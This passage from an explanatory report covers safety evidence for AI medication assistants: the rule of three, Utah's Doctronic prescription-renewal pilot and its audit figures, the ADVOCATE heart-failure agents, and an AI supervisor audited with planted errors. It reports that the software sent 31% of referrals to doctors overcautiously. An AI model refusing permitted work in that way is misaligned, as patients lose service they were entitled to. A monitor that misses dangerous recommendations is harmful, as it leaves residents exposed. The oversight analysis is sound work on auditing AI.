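A company might report that its assistant has made 250 offers without a serious harm. That is encouraging, but it is compatible with a risk that most homes would refuse. If the risk of serious harm in each case is p, the chance of n cases in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest risk that the clean run leaves plausible:

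(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If an assistant causes no serious harm in n test cases, the upper limit on its risk of serious harm per case is about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 250 cases without serious harm, the limit is 1.2%. To show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, a company needs 3,000 such cases, or about 4,750 cases in total if one of them causes serious harm.

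Even a good assistant can fail this rule. One with a true risk of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a serious harm. So a single harm should stop the trial and start an investigation, but not automatically end the project. The home must define serious harm in advance, for example as an injury or a period of sedation that needs medical treatment, or people will be tempted to reclassify the first one.

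The cases also have to be reasonably independent. Three thousand offers to 40 residents amount to 75 offers each, and if a danger affects one person in 100, about two-thirds of homes that size would have no resident it affects. At one extra dose per resident per week, a 40-resident home would take about 17 months to reach 3,000 doses, while ten such homes would take less than two months between them. If the company updates the software every month, even the ten homes' total would mix cases from different versions.

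When a carer supervises the assistant and blocks every dangerous offer it makes, the absence of harm shows only that the assistant and the carer are safe together. To assess the assistant alone, the auditor has to count the blocked offers and judge what would have happened if each had gone ahead.

### Utah's test of prescription renewals

Utah is testing staged release on real prescriptions. Since January 2026, software from Doctronic has handled requests to renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was signed in October 2025 and allows renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days, but no new prescriptions or changes to treatment.

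The patient starts the process. She proves her identity, photographs the label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and whether the drug still works. The software also checks a national prescription database. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. Under the contract, the company must log every decision for later review.

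The pilot excludes controlled substances, injectables, drugs that need routine laboratory tests and short courses of antibiotics, according to a May memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). Benzodiazepines and zolpidem are controlled substances in the United States, so the software can't renew them. But the list of 192 drugs attached to the contract included diphenhydramine and hydroxyzine, with insomnia among their uses. Both are sedating antihistamines, which the Beers panel advises older people to avoid. Excluding controlled substances is therefore a poor way to screen out drugs that are dangerous in old age, because that legal category is designed to prevent addiction.

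Doctors' checks become lighter in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

By the rule of three, a clean first phase would still leave a risk of up to 1.2% per patient, and 1,000 more clean cases would lower that limit to about 0.24%. The third phase could miss a new fault for some time. If the software handled 1,000 renewals a month and a fault affected 1% of them, a 5% sample would include no faulty renewals in about three months out of five.

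The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that phase two of the pilot will start only after phase one has shown consistent safety, and that officials can change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. The contract names the benchmarks, such as the rate of agreement with doctors, but gives no pass mark for any of them. A care home should write down its own pass marks before the first result arrives.

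### What the doctors agreed with

Doctors' agreement with Doctronic's software has been reported as both 91% and 97%. Both figures come from the state's data sheet on the first five months, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

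The right figure for agreement is 91%. The 97% also counts renewals that the first doctor questioned but a second opinion supported. As Fierce Healthcare describes the process, nobody gave a second opinion on the renewals the first doctor approved, and some of those might have drawn an objection too.

The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors thought the referral was right in 69% of these cases and overcautious in 31%. Over all requests, the first doctor therefore agreed with the software about 85% of the time. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling the excess caution "appropriate" for a new system.

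The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. That comparison is useful because it would be unfair to expect software to agree with doctors more often than they agree among themselves. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not have known that anything was missing. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. A nurse who audits a care assistant from its own decision records can miss omissions in the same way, so some of her checks should start with the resident.

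Evidence of safety is also limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the office of any serious safety incident. In its analyses, Doctronic itself rated disagreements between its software and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, and the reports on the five-month results give percentages without the number of cases. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

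The main limitation of the Utah pilot as evidence about care assistants is that patients ask for the renewal. Their request shows that they want the medicine and an earlier prescription shows why, so the software only has to decide whether the medicine is still suitable. The pilot can't show how often software would be right about a need that nobody had mentioned, and its results don't include people who needed a renewal but never asked.

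### The medical board's objection, and the expansion

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signers complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because without one a patient can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

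That reply is sound for phase one but doesn't answer the objection to phases two and three. The American College of Physicians raised the same concern in June about renewals that no doctor reviews at the time. The state partly supports the critics in its May memo, acknowledging that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. But it also points out that doctors and pharmacists often renew medicines with little information themselves, so the fair comparison is with ordinary practice.

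The objection led to changes. The May memo proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal, with any "yes" going to a doctor. According to the slides, the state has removed one drug from the list. An audit should produce corrections like these, and a care home could get them earlier by showing its plans to nurses and pharmacists before launch.

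By October 2026, Utah had gone further, with a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues adults' first prescriptions for acne creams and other topical treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. Two other new pilots, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy, had not begun. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has brought in outside evaluators.

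One hundred cases without an error still leave a risk of up to 3%, which may be tolerable for an acne cream but would not be for a sedative. Nolla's software also has to make a new diagnosis from photographs and answers, so Doctronic's results are weak evidence of how well it will perform. TechTarget cites the Stanford health-law professor Michelle Mello on the danger of such "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it first faced.

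Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in the ASCO article whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the renewal programme, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### An AI supervisor, and its auditor

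A federal programme is instead seeking FDA authorisation for care agents. In September 2026 ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, announced the teams for ADVOCATE, a four-year programme worth $62.7 million. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, will build agents that look after people with heart failure between visits to a clinician. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* says such agents should be able to adjust medications autonomously. The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months.

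Tempus plans continuous monitoring, with a deeper analysis when something meaningful changes, so its agent could notice a problem before the patient mentions it. This is closer to acting on an inferred need than anything in Utah. Updoc separates conversation from clinical authority by requiring a set of rules written by clinicians to approve each action its language model proposes, much like a gate outside the model in a care assistant. Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, will run agents in "shadow mode" (equivalent to silent running) and in randomised trials.

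Stanford University will build a separate AI to supervise the agents once they are in use. It will work in three steps, each needing more computing than the last. A filter picks out unusual behaviour, fixed rules screen it, and an auditing agent investigates and explains its reasoning claim by claim. The supervisor could read every decision, which night nurses don't have time to do.

The supervisor would also need auditing. Its first filter may not send a dangerous recommendation that looks ordinary on for more careful checks, and no alarm would be raised. Auditors should therefore examine a random sample of the decisions that the supervisor passed, and also plant known errors in test records. If the supervisor catches all of 30 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. Catching all of 300 would lower that limit to 1%.

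If an agent makes one dangerous recommendation in 100 and its supervisor misses one in ten of those, then one in 1,000 recommendations will be dangerous and get through. This assumes that the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. More would get through if both relied on the same incomplete record.

ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to assess ADVOCATE's technical performance and clinical outcomes. The laboratory doesn't answer to the companies it evaluates, which is the most important condition for an auditor. But its contract is with the agency that runs the programme, and somebody will have to take over the auditing when the programme ends. In a care home, the auditor should be able to publish a bad result and suspend the assistant's offers without permission from the company or the manager who bought the assistant.

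### Who answers for a harmful dose

Responsibility is already unclear in Utah, where a doctor's name appears on each renewal. The state has agreed not to take licensing action against doctors who lend their names to renewals without direct contact with the patient. Injured patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memo proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said courts have not yet settled whether the company has the responsibility a prescriber normally would. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

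A care home can settle more of this beforehand, because different failures leave different traces in the decision record. Suppose the woman in the hallway receives too much paracetamol:

| What went wrong | What the records show | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| The prescriber set the limit too high for her | Everyone followed the plan | The prescriber |
| A carer gave a dose and did not enter it | The assistant read an incomplete record | The carer, and the home if it left her no time to write |
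| An update restarted the dose count at midnight | The assistant's count disagrees with the administration record | The company, and the home if it skipped the retest |
| The assistant mistook her for her neighbour | The identity and the room don't match | The company, and the carer if she gave the tablets without checking |
| The home approved an offer her plan did not support | The permission carries a staff member's name | That person and the home |

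A court might divide the blame differently. The table also creates a risk that the carer will be blamed, because she is the last person to touch the tablets and the easiest to accuse. If the home gives her ten seconds to approve an offer and no way to see the dose count, her approval should not make her responsible for the company's fault.

The contract with the company should prohibit waivers like the one in Doctronic's terms, require insurance that covers unrequested offers, and guarantee that the home can see the decision records even if the company closes. After a harmful dose, the woman or whoever represents her should receive the record for that night without going to court.
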